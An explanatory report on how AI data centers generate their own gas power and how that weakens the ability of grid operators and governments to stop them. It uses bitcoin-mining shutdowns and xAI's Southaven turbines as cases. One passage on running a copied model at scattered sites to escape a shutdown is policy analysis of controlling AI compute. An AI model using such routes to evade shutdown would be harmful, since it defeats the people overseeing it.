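# On-site and behind-the-meter power for AI data centers, and what it does to human control over them

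## What it means for a data center to make its own power

A data center is a building or campus full of computers. It has on-site power when its owner generates electricity at the site, or takes it straight from a plant next door, instead of drawing it from the public grid. A data center that trains and runs the most capable AI systems needs hundreds of megawatts (MW), and the biggest need more than a gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW, or about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Until 2024 nearly all of that power came over the grid, and on-site generators were kept for outages. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought gas-burning generators on trailers to a site in Memphis, Tennessee, and had its first computers running about four months after work on the site began. Other developers followed, and by October 2026 they had announced more than 100 GW of on-site power (Thomas, 2026, *Data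 Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*), though only a few gigawatts were running.

Many of the figures about on-site power come from two companies that sell data on it. Cleanview, which Thomas runs, sells a tracker of private gas plants that it updates daily. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, sells institutions a forecast of power supply called the *Energy Model*. Both companies benefit when the trend toward on-site power looks large, and SemiAnalysis openly argues for it. Their forecasts deserve more caution than their counts, because much of the counting rests on permits, company filings and satellite images. The counting sometimes shows less activity than the publicity suggests. For example, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that images of one much-publicized "private power grid" showed no noticeable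 construction for months.

### The meter and the four kinds of connection

A meter counts electricity at the point where a site's wires meet the grid's. "Behind-the-meter" means only that equipment is on the site's side of that point, as its own switchgear, batteries and generators are, while substations, transmission lines and public power plants are in front of the meter. COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* (2026), a University of Texas white paper, defines the term as generation that the customer owns on its own side of the utility meter. A site that fits this definition can still have a very large grid connection.

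People use "behind-the-meter" interchangeably with "off-grid", "islanded" and "microgrid". *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) instead sorts sites into four types by their grid connection. At a grid-supplied site, the grid carries the whole load and local generators only back it up. A grid-parallel site can run on its own generators and the grid at the same time. An export-only site runs on its own generators and can send surplus power to the grid, but cannot draw power from it for the computers. An off-grid site has no working grid connection.

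The term "grid-parallel" covers a wide range of arrangements. Holbrook and colleagues take a data center that needs 1,000 MW and vary the size of the local plant and the import limit, which is the most the site may draw from the grid. The last two columns below are calculated by subtraction, assuming the site runs at full load.

| Local plant | Import limit | Supply left if the grid connection opens | Supply left if the whole local plant fails |
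|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |

In the bottom row, the grid is a minor supplier. If the plant goes down, the operators must find at least 750 MW elsewhere, such as from batteries or backup generators, or switch off that much computing. If the grid goes down, they can replace the power they lose, provided the plant can run steadily on its own. The top row is the reverse. All three sites have generation behind the meter, but a grid operator who cut the connection would take away three quarters of the power at one site and none at the other two.

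Texas has started to include the arrangement in the bottom row in its rules. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, now has a category for campuses that bring new generation and accept a cap on how much power they draw from the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW load that never draws more than 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT presents this as a way to switch on more of a campus within the limits of existing transmission lines, and says it is not a faster route to a connection.

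In the export-only case, a data center is still on the grid if its circuits join those of a grid-connected plant. This case is the one most easily mistaken for independence, because no power flows in from the grid. Every generator on an alternating-current network turns in step, at 60 cycles a second in the United States, and a disturbance anywhere shifts that frequency for everyone, including the data center. The data center also benefits from inertia, the resistance to sudden change that comes from thousands of tons of spinning machinery elsewhere on the network.

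Co-location, which means placing a data center beside a power plant and sharing the plant's grid connection, gives the data center limited independence if the public grid has first claim on the plant's power in an emergency. In May 2026, the Texas utility commission (PUCT) approved such an arrangement between a 760 MW data center and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. According to ERCOT, the two co-location arrangements approved by then both require that, within 30 minutes of an instruction, the data center cut its consumption or switch to backup and the plant return its full output to the grid.

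### Islands, bridges and backup

A data center wired to run on its own power may still spend most of the year connected to the grid. When it needs to disconnect, it opens its grid breaker, a switch that can interrupt a very large current, and carries on with local power. This is called islanding. The US Department of Energy's definition of a microgrid covers both sites that can island and sites with no grid connection at all, so a developer who announces a "microgrid" has told the public little. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that the word is popular partly because it lets developers avoid saying "gas".

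An islanded data center has to supply its own inertia and fault current, as well as enough power to meet its load. A connected plant relies on the grid for both. Fault current is the rush of electricity into a short circuit that triggers protective breakers to open. AI training makes islanding harder because thousands of chips start and pause together, and the load can swing by megawatts in less than a second.

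Most private plants now being built are meant to be a data center's main power source only until it gets a grid connection. On-site generation used this way is called bridge power. In Sterling, Virginia, the local utility told the developer Vantage Data Centers that a connection was many years away, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines with a combined capacity of 132 MW. They have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025, and Vantage still plans to connect to the grid eventually. Once a site is connected, turbines like these can become its emergency supply or move to another site.

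Temporary on-site power can last for years, and some sites have no plan to connect to the grid. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run for its first five years on a dedicated 366 MW set of small gas generators, which may join the local utility's system only after that. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM, the regional grid.

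Other developers want their own plant to be the main source of power, with the grid as backup when it fails. The backup improves reliability, which engineers count in "nines". Three nines, or 99.9%, allows about nine hours without power in a year, and two nines allows more than three and a half days. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the US grid averaged 99.93% over ten years, or about six hours of outage a year. An isolated plant needs spare machines to match that, and they are the main reason on-site power usually costs more than grid power. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for two or three nines without the grid and expect one more nine after they connect.

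That extra nine used to matter a great deal. It matters less to AI companies because large training clusters often break down for reasons unrelated to power, so their software has to handle interruptions anyway. Many of the AI data centers that Meta builds for itself aim for two nines and have no backup generators. As buyers accept more interruptions, one of the best reasons to stay connected to the grid weakens. Because bridge power is temporary and backups arrive late, what a grid operator could do to a particular campus also depends on the year.

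### Why developers avoid the grid

The main reason is the wait for a grid connection, and the most quoted figure is seven years. That figure comes from a letter that Dominion Energy, the utility for the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, sent in August 2024. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) reports that connecting a large data center had been taking three to four years, and that Dominion expected to add one to three more, for a new range of roughly four to seven. The new range applied only to sites that need more than 100 MW, and projects that Dominion had already evaluated kept their place. Seven years is therefore the top of one utility's range, but that range covers the sites that AI companies want to build.

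Other regions have queues too. AEP Ohio, a utility around Columbus, stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023 and resumed in July 2025. In Texas, requests from large customers rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW less than a year later. Much of this demand is speculative. Developers who fear a long wait file with several utilities at once, and each utility must study the request. The studies lengthen the wait for everybody, which encourages more filing. Pandey and colleagues report that AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, and that 68% of that capacity was requested by developers who did not control any land.

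A place in the queue does not guarantee power on time either. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or breakers are unavailable, often without penalty. A private plant gives the buyer control over the schedule, but it can still be slow to build because air permits can take a year or more and pipelines longer.

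Building a private power plant is worth the trouble because delay means lost revenue. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI computers can take in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per GW. A September 2025 contract supports this estimate. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a firm that rents out computing, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey, which Thomas calculates is $11.6 million per MW per year, or $11.6 billion per GW. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a private power plant at about $5 billion per GW of IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and losses. The plant therefore costs about as much as five or six months of that revenue.

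The $5 billion figure looks reasonable. Pandey and colleagues put the installed price of gas engines at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt at the end of 2025. A plant needs much more capacity than the computers it feeds, because it also runs the cooling and needs spare units. At one Texas campus, the plan is for 2.3 GW of engines to support 1.4 GW of IT capacity. At that ratio, engines would cost around $3 billion per GW of IT capacity, and fuel cells, at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, would cost about $5 billion to $6.6 billion. Prices have been rising since then.

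Holbrook and colleagues also say that a company selling the output of its own AI models can earn $100 billion a year per GW at gross margins above 90%, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. Those earnings describe a very good year for the strongest sellers and could change quickly with prices or competition. The decision to build on-site power does not depend on them. For a 200 MW site, starting six months early is worth $1 billion or more in rent, and a less efficient generator is a small expense by comparison. Rent has to cover chips and buildings too, but once a company has bought those, they earn nothing until they have electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might end up with chips in inventory that it could not plug in.

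### The machines

Most power companies would prefer to buy heavy-duty gas turbines of around 400 MW and run them in a combined cycle, which uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and turns more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Few data center developers can get these turbines because utilities want them too. Holbrook and colleagues say the first open delivery slots now fall after 2030. Assembly then takes about two years. The makers have been slow to expand because they remember how orders collapsed after a boom in the early 2000s, and because only four Western firms produce the blades, which jet engines also need. Buyers in a hurry buy delivery slots from other customers, and one slot sold for 16% above the fixed factory price.

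So developers buy smaller equipment, from almost anyone who has it:

- Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to spin a generator, mostly 30 to 60 MW each, and they reach full output in five to ten minutes.
- Industrial gas turbines work on the same principle but start from a simpler, cooler-running design for use on the ground, at 5 to 50 MW each and with a start of about 20 minutes.
- Reciprocating engines are piston engines like a car's on a much larger scale, from 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a big campus needs hundreds of them.
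- Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without a flame, which cuts air pollution and makes permits easier at roughly twice the price per kilowatt.
- Batteries generate nothing, but they absorb the swings of AI training and fill the gap when a generator trips.

The switch to small machines has brought in some unlikely suppliers, including a maker of cruise ship engines and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Nuclear reactors and solar panels with batteries are also options, but Pandey and colleagues expected gas to supply most of the new on-site power for about three years. Nearly all of these plants therefore depend on a gas pipeline.

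A grid operator can cut off an ordinary data center by opening a breaker, and the computers then run only until the backup power runs out. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator ERCOT do this to customers above 75 MW when the grid is under strain. But if a campus uses 1,000 MW and can generate 1,200 MW itself, disconnecting it from the grid might not stop any of its computers. When the customer owns the power plant, who outside the campus can still stop the computers, by law or by physical means? How quickly could they do it, and is it safer if they can?

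## Bitcoin mining on flared and stranded gas

Bitcoin miners ran computers on private power years before AI developers did, and several governments tried to shut them down. Their history offers some evidence on whether a private generator can keep computers running against a state's wishes. It starts at oil wells, where miners generated power from gas that nobody was collecting.

### Why oil companies burn gas

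Oil usually comes out of the ground with natural gas. A truck can carry the oil away, but the gas needs a pipeline and a processing plant. If there is no pipeline, or it is full, the oil company burns the gas in an open flame called a flare. Gas with no route to a buyer is called stranded gas.

Cavness (2021), in *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation*, told North Dakota legislators that companies in the state flared 200 million to 500 million cubic feet of gas a day. Cavness co-founded Crusoe, which set up bitcoin mines at oil wells, and had a commercial interest in the problem. Cavness said companies flare gas because badlands are hard to lay pipe across, some landowners refuse a right of way, processing plants and compressors break down, and exploratory wells are drilled before companies know whether a pipeline would pay.

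Flaring has grown since then. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* puts global flaring in 2025 at 167 billion cubic meters, the most since 2019. Much of this gas burns at sites that produce too little of it to interest the gas industry. The World Bank's *Financing Solutions to Reduce Natural Gas Flaring and Methane Emissions* attributes 60% of flaring emissions to roughly 2,000 medium-sized flares. According to *Financing Solutions*, capturing the gas from a single flare of 1 million cubic feet a day does not offer an attractive return, although capturing it from a cluster of such flares might.

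### How a container of computers earns money from it

Bitcoin mining needs little besides electricity and specialized computers. The computers make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer adds the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and collects new bitcoins and fees. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the income. A guess made in a Montana oil field is worth the same as one made in a city, and sending the answer takes very little data.

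Crusoe brought generators and computers to oil sites to use gas that would otherwise be flared. *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation*, Crusoe's slides for New Mexico legislators, describes the steps. First the oil company fits a valve to the pipe that feeds the flare. Crusoe then trucks in a generator on a trailer and a container of computers, sets up a satellite dish and starts the machines. The work takes four to nine days once the equipment is on site. Crusoe buys the gas at the valve, so the oil company earns a little from gas it was burning and has less flaring to justify to regulators. The flare stays in place as a backup and burns the gas whenever the computers stop.

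The smallest package needs 300,000 cubic feet of gas a day and a 50-by-75-foot plot. Crusoe reports that the business turned 27 billion cubic feet of gas into 3.3 terawatt-hours of electricity over its life. At that rate, the smallest package supplies about 1.5 MW. The site needs only a 25-megabit-per-second satellite link, which is slower than many home connections.

### From oil wells to AI campuses

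Cavness and Chase Lochmiller, a technology entrepreneur, started Crusoe in 2018. By March 2021 it had 38 systems running in Colorado, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. *Crusoe Energy Systems*, a World Bank case study from around that time, describes one large oil producer with 18 of Crusoe's modules at seven sites. Most of that producer's wells sold their gas into pipelines, and it used Crusoe only where pipeline capacity was short.

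Crusoe (2023) reported about 80 MW of computing at the end of 2022, most of it running on gas that would otherwise have been flared. That same year it began renting out AI computing. According to Contrary Research, the service started with a few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, at a remote data center in Montana. As demand grew, Crusoe added sites in Virginia and Texas.

In 2024 Crusoe broke ground on a 1.2 GW AI campus in Abilene, Texas, which became OpenAI's first Stargate site. Thomas reports that Crusoe finished installing 360 MW of gas turbines there in January 2026 as bridge power. By then the company had left the oil fields; Crusoe (2025) announced in March 2025 that it was selling its mining business to NYDIG, a bitcoin and power company. The business had deployed more than 425 containers, with over 250 MW of capacity, across seven US states and Argentina. CNBC's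 *Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit* adds that Crusoe kept a major stake in the combined business. By June 2026 Crusoe's contracted AI capacity was close to 5 GW.

Crusoe describes this as one continuous idea, bringing computers to the energy, but the scale changed so much that the fuel supply had to change too. In seven years in the oil fields, Crusoe built about a fifth of the capacity planned for Abilene. At its past rate of conversion, generating 1 GW takes about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, the low end of Cavness's figure for all the flaring in North Dakota. The world's flares could in principle supply around 80 GW, but a company couldn't gather enough of that gas in one place at any single oil field without building the pipelines whose absence caused the flaring.

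| | Flare-gas mining site | 1 GW AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 15 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Gas burned per day, if gas-powered | 0.4 to 3 million cubic feet | About 200 million cubic feet |
| Equivalent in Crusoe's average containers | 3 to 25 | About 1,700 |
| Data link | Satellite is enough | High-capacity fiber |
| Time to install | Days, after delivery | Months to years |

The range for the mining site comes from Hart Energy, a trade publisher, though some of Crusoe's systems were larger. The gas and container figures are calculated from Crusoe's totals.

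### China's ban

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was shrinking even before the government outlawed mining in June 2021. It fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance).

A great many machines did stop. The computing power of the whole bitcoin network fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on June 27. Analysts can estimate this total without knowing where any machine is. By December it was back at 194, mostly because miners had moved abroad or expanded there. Computing power in the United States rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 the following January.

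It is less clear how much mining continued inside China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives China's reported share as zero in July and August 2021, then 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Centre locates miners from data that mining pools supply, and miners can disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. The Centre attributes the jump to many Chinese miners who never stopped, but hid behind foreign addresses at first and grew more confident over time.

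The Centre also lists off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways miners avoided detection. It relies on a news report for this and does not estimate how much of the mining was off-grid. Later accounts are no more precise. The Energy Mag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) says that mining never left China and "just moved off-grid", but acknowledges that public data do not show where in the country it takes place. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), which draws on Reuters, puts China's share of Bitcoin mining at 14% and attributes the revival to cheap electricity and surplus data centers in provinces such as Xinjiang. Miners who rent space in surplus data centers are probably using ordinary grid power. The figures are good evidence that mining continued despite the national ban, but weak evidence that private generators were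 the reason, because the numbers would be the same if local officials had ignored the mining.

### Kazakhstan's disconnections

Many of the miners who left China went to Kazakhstan, which had 18% of the world's mining by August 2021. Mining soon took more than 7% of the country's generating capacity, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and a power surplus became a shortage. The government changed the law so that KEGOC, the state grid operator, could limit or cut miners' power during shortages.

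Xive, a company that hosts other people's mining machines, lost power at an industrial site that held almost half of its operation. The Edge Singapore reports that after the site filed government paperwork about its miners, the power went off about half the time, then 80% of the time, and within weeks completely. The threat of disconnection gave Xive a reason to want its own power plant. Its co-founder, Didar Bekbauov, told Forkast, in *Kazakhstan, hotbed for crypto mining, mulls restrictions amid power shortages*, that the company was looking for gas generators, wind turbines and solar panels.

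Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022) reports that KEGOC, Kazakhstan's grid operator, cut off power to mining companies across the country for a week in January 2022. A blackout still struck the next day, after a major power line disconnected. Earlier that month, a week-long internet shutdown had also forced miners to suspend work, and having their own generators would not have helped.

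Inspectors then stopped 34 illegal, unregistered mines in three days in February, according to the government's announcement *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The mines had a combined load of 202 MW, or about 6 MW each on average, which is within the size range of a flare-gas site. In March, CoinDesk (2022) reported that another 106 mines had stopped operating, 51 of which had been forced to. The official statement named the former president's brother and the chairman of a power company among the people involved in mining.

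The grid gave the state a quick way to stop miners, but only as long as the power companies cooperated. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* describes how power companies in the east of the country secretly supplied miners for two years. The government now also has a financial reason to leave some mines on. Under rules described in Orda.kz's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto*, companies with data centers of at least 150 MW can apply for ten-year power contracts, and in return they give the state a tenth of what they mine after electricity costs.

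### Québec's tariff

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, made power interruptions part of the terms of its electricity rate for miners. It had received requests for more than 18,000 MW, many times what it could offer them. In April 2019, the province's energy regulator approved a separate customer class for miners and set aside 300 MW for it, according to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's new framework for digital currency miners*.

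The tariff applies to mining installations of 50 kilowatts or more. Under the terms in Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), the utility can order a miner to cut its demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Hydro-Québec can give notice by phone or email, and it treats a customer who doesn't answer as having refused.

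A miner that refuses to stay within the 5% limit pays one Canadian dollar per kilowatt-hour for the excess, about 23 times the normal energy charge for a large miner. In June 2026 Hydro-Québec proposed tripling that normal charge but did not propose changing the notice period or the 300 hours.

The penalty works on miners because a kilowatt-hour of mining normally earns far less than a dollar. AI computing, by contrast, brings in rental income that Thomas puts at $10 million to $12 million per MW a year, or US$1.14 to US$1.37 for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Even after paying for cooling, an AI company facing Québec's penalty would probably make more by continuing to run. A tariff meant to interrupt AI computing would need a much higher penalty, or the authority to disconnect that Texas has.

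### How far the comparison goes

A bitcoin miner who loses power gives up only the income for those hours, because mining consists of guesses that don't depend on earlier ones. AI training can also resume after an interruption, but expensive chips sit idle in the meantime. AI companies therefore have more reason than miners to resist a shutdown, and they also have more money to spend on avoiding one.

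AI data centers are much harder to hide than Bitcoin mines. The Chinese miners who stayed in business could split their machines among small sites and disguise their internet addresses. Thomas writes that the computers used to train a model must be kept together to limit delays in passing data between them. Spreading training over several campuses requires very fast fiber between them. Either way, the facilities are large enough to photograph from space, and they need permits and suppliers that leave records. Inspectors in Kazakhstan found 6 MW mines in a few days, so no government would have trouble finding a 1 GW campus.

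After finding a campus, authorities still need a way to shut it down. Those in Kazakhstan could cut power to registered miners from a control room because the miners used the public grid. To stop a campus with its own plant, authorities would have to act against the owner, the plant or the fuel supply. Even the miners in the oil fields depended on the oil company, which controlled the well and could shut off the gas.

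Mining is a closer guide to what could happen with existing AI models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and text answers need little bandwidth. Crusoe's first GPUs in Montana were a small step in that direction. Someone with a copy of a capable model could run it in containers at scattered sites, and a government trying to shut them down would have much the same problem China had with its miners.

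## xAI's Colossus in Memphis and Southaven: gas turbines on trailers

Like the bitcoin miners in the oil fields, xAI started with gas generators that arrived by truck. Its two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, run its chatbot, Grok. VoltaGrid, which supplies power from mobile gas generators, began delivering them to the first site, Colossus 1, in June 2024, and the first group of chips had power by early September. Thomas estimates that the same building in Virginia would have opened in 2031 if it had waited for the grid. That estimate uses the longest wait in Dominion's range, but even the shortest would have meant opening in 2028.

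Colossus 1 later got a grid connection, which allowed its on-site generation to move into a backup role. But Floodlight's investigation *A different set of rules* used drones with heat-sensing cameras and found some of the site's 15 permitted turbines still running in late January 2026.

### What AI training does to a generator

The generators at Colossus 1 had trouble with the computers' rapidly changing demand for power. Holbrook and colleagues report that it rose and fell by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. This happens because, when companies train large models, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then stop to exchange results before the next step. A chip draws much more power while it calculates than while it waits, and the chips all wait at the same time, so demand changes across the whole building at once.

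A gas turbine can't change its fuel supply that quickly, so when demand jumps, the extra energy comes first from the spinning machine. The hot gas keeps pushing one end of the shaft as before, while the generator at the other end suddenly becomes harder to turn, so the shaft twists slightly. When the chips pause, it springs back. Every shaft has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth, called torsional modes. Load swings at one of those frequencies make the twisting build up, which fatigues the metal. At Colossus 1, the swings were shortening the working life of the shafts. On the public grid, the inertia of many other machines would have absorbed part of each jolt.

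The swings can also make a plant dirtier. Holbrook and colleagues explain that modern low-pollution turbines keep their emissions down only above roughly half of full output, or about 35% with upgrades. Below that, the controls switch to a more stable but dirtier flame.

xAI's answer was batteries, beginning with 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, which are battery units the size of a shipping container. An example with made-up round numbers shows how they help. Suppose a cluster draws 160 MW while its chips calculate and 140 MW while they exchange results, and goes through this cycle four times a second. The turbines run at a steady 150 MW.

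1. The chips begin to calculate, and demand jumps to 160 MW. The battery's inverter, the electronics that convert its direct current to alternating current, responds within milliseconds and supplies the missing 10 MW.
2. An eighth of a second later, the chips pause and demand drops to 140 MW. The turbines are now making 10 MW too much, and the inverter reverses direction and charges the battery with it.
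3. The cycle repeats. The battery takes in about as much as it gives out, and the turbines make up the small losses. The controls keep it partly charged so that it can go on doing both.
4. If the training run crashes, demand falls much further and stays low. The battery takes in the surplus while the turbines cut their fuel at a pace they can manage.

Each burst in the first step is 10 MW for an eighth of a second. That is about 0.35 kilowatt-hours, or what a microwave oven uses in 20 minutes. A battery that smooths these fast swings therefore has to deliver a lot of power but needs to store very little energy. The fourth step needs far more of both. A 150 MW battery can deliver many times the power of the swings at Colossus 1, so xAI was probably also preparing for crashes and failed turbines.

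### Colossus 2 and the state line

Colossus 2 is on Tulane Road in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. Its power plant is across the border in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Holbrook and colleagues see this as an example of developers choosing their regulator. Shelby County, Tennessee, had handled the air permit for Colossus 1, but xAI brought the new plant under Mississippi's rules by generating the electricity in Southaven.

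Turbines on trailers began to arrive within weeks. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a July 30 settlement between the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, lists every trailer unit with its capacity, arrival date and shut-off deadline. The totals below come from adding up that list.

| Date | Trailer turbines at Southaven | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW |
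| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW |
| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | 1,486 MW |
| After December 31, 2026, if xAI meets its deadlines | 42 | 1,200 MW |

These figures count all the equipment on site, some of which was always idle. When Floodlight flew its drone over Southaven in January, 15 of the 27 turbines were running. Thomas counted 1,498 MW of turbines operating across both Colossus sites in mid-2026, about three quarters of all the on-site power then running at US data centers.

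The turbines on trailers are bridge power, a temporary supply that xAI plans to follow with a larger private plant. In March 2026 Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, told President Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 GW as the supercomputer's "primary source", according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was merging with xAI at the time and now owns it.

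Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI wrote in a court brief of October 12 that its Southaven facilities now support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as Grok. The brief also lists the US Department of War among xAI's customers and users. An order to stop the turbines could therefore disrupt the models of three leading AI companies, two of which have no control over the plant.

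### How a US air permit works

A company that burns gas on this scale in the United States normally needs an air permit, which gives officials some control over a plant that no grid operator can disconnect. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the national rules, and states or counties usually issue the permits.

Regulators begin with a plant's potential to emit, the tonnage of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. For gas generators, the pollutants that matter most are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. A simple gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of either must go through a full federal review, called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, before construction. The developer models the effect on local air, usually supplies a year of monitoring data, and has to install the best available pollution controls.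 The public gets at least 30 days to comment, and the agency has a year to decide once the application is complete.

A plant that emits 100 tons a year also needs a Title V operating permit. This permit puts all the plant's obligations in one enforceable document that lasts five years, and both the EPA and the public can challenge it. The developer applies for it within a year of starting up, so only the construction permit can delay a project. Where the air already fails a federal standard, the 250-ton threshold drops to 100 tons or less, and the developer must pay for offsets, which are emission cuts at other polluters nearby.

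Some developers stay under 250 tons by accepting a legal cap on running hours or fuel, as Oracle tried to do at Project Jupiter in New Mexico. This is harder for larger plants. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good controls, emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW. A 1.2 GW plant with the same controls would emit nearly 1,200 tons.

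A portable engine that stays at a site for less than 12 months counts as a "nonroad engine" and doesn't need this kind of permit. Holbrook and colleagues say this exemption covers only piston engines, because a federal emission standard applies to any turbine that burns 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour or more. The EPA confirmed this in January 2026. The smallest turbines at Southaven are rated at 16.5 MW, so they would burn more than five times that amount even at 100% efficiency.

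### Mississippi's exemption and permit

Mississippi let xAI run its turbines without a permit under a state rule. In a letter of July 29, 2025, the state's Department of Environmental Quality agreed that a turbine counted as a "mobile source" if it stayed fixed to a portable unit and remained on site for 12 months or less. Though mobile in this narrow sense, each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to the NAACP's lawyers as cited in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

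The exemption also didn't limit the number of turbines. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that xAI kept adding turbines without notifying the state beforehand and had 46 by May. When the outlet asked the department whether there was a maximum, the department said it was "evaluating the situation".

The state finally set shut-off dates in the July 2026 order. xAI accepted a date for each trailer already there and could bring in no more after July 15. Most of the trailers must shut off within a year of their arrival. The state gave 13 of them up to five extra months because the permanent turbines were late. Those 13 and one other trailer have catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The remaining 55, with 87% of the capacity, rely on water injection to limit nitrogen oxides. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that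 the order would allow another year of illegal pollution (*Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*).

The permanent plant went through the full federal review in about seven months. On March 10, 2026, the state's Permit Board voted unanimously to allow 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports xAI's estimate that the turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year. The NAACP's lawyers estimate that the first 27 trailers, with less than half the capacity, could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides alone. The two estimates come from opposing sides and cover different pollutants, but the gap suggests that the permit's controls matter a great deal.

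The NAACP appealed the permit, arguing that the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard and that the state should have required offsets. xAI says the area officially meets the standard. The Mississippi permit board held a hearing on November 9 and 10 and upheld its decision to allow the turbines, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

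### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue a polluter in federal court, even if the state is satisfied. The NAACP sent xAI the required notice on February 13, 2026, and sued in April over the 27 turbines then at Southaven. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups that represent the NAACP. Its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* lists the suit's demands, including the best available pollution controls, a fine for every day of violation, and an order to stop the unpermitted turbines. On May 6 the lawyers also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued.

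The two sides mainly disagree about whether the turbines count as "mobile". xAI says that its turbines are temporary, that Mississippi approved them in writing, and that air monitoring shows no violations. The NAACP's lawyers answer that the exemption for portable equipment was meant for much smaller machines. They also point out that under federal law a turbine on a trailer can be stationary, because it doesn't move itself while it runs.

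The federal government took xAI's side. On June 15 the Department of Justice, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported the request, as did a Pentagon official, who said that the military uses Grok. In October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but couldn't end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

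On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the ruling that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules. The ruling removes the state's basis for letting xAI operate without permits. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it would have to do if it did. The plaintiffs' claims have grown as the plant has expanded, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 20 times the federal threshold.

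### Has anyone stopped a running turbine?

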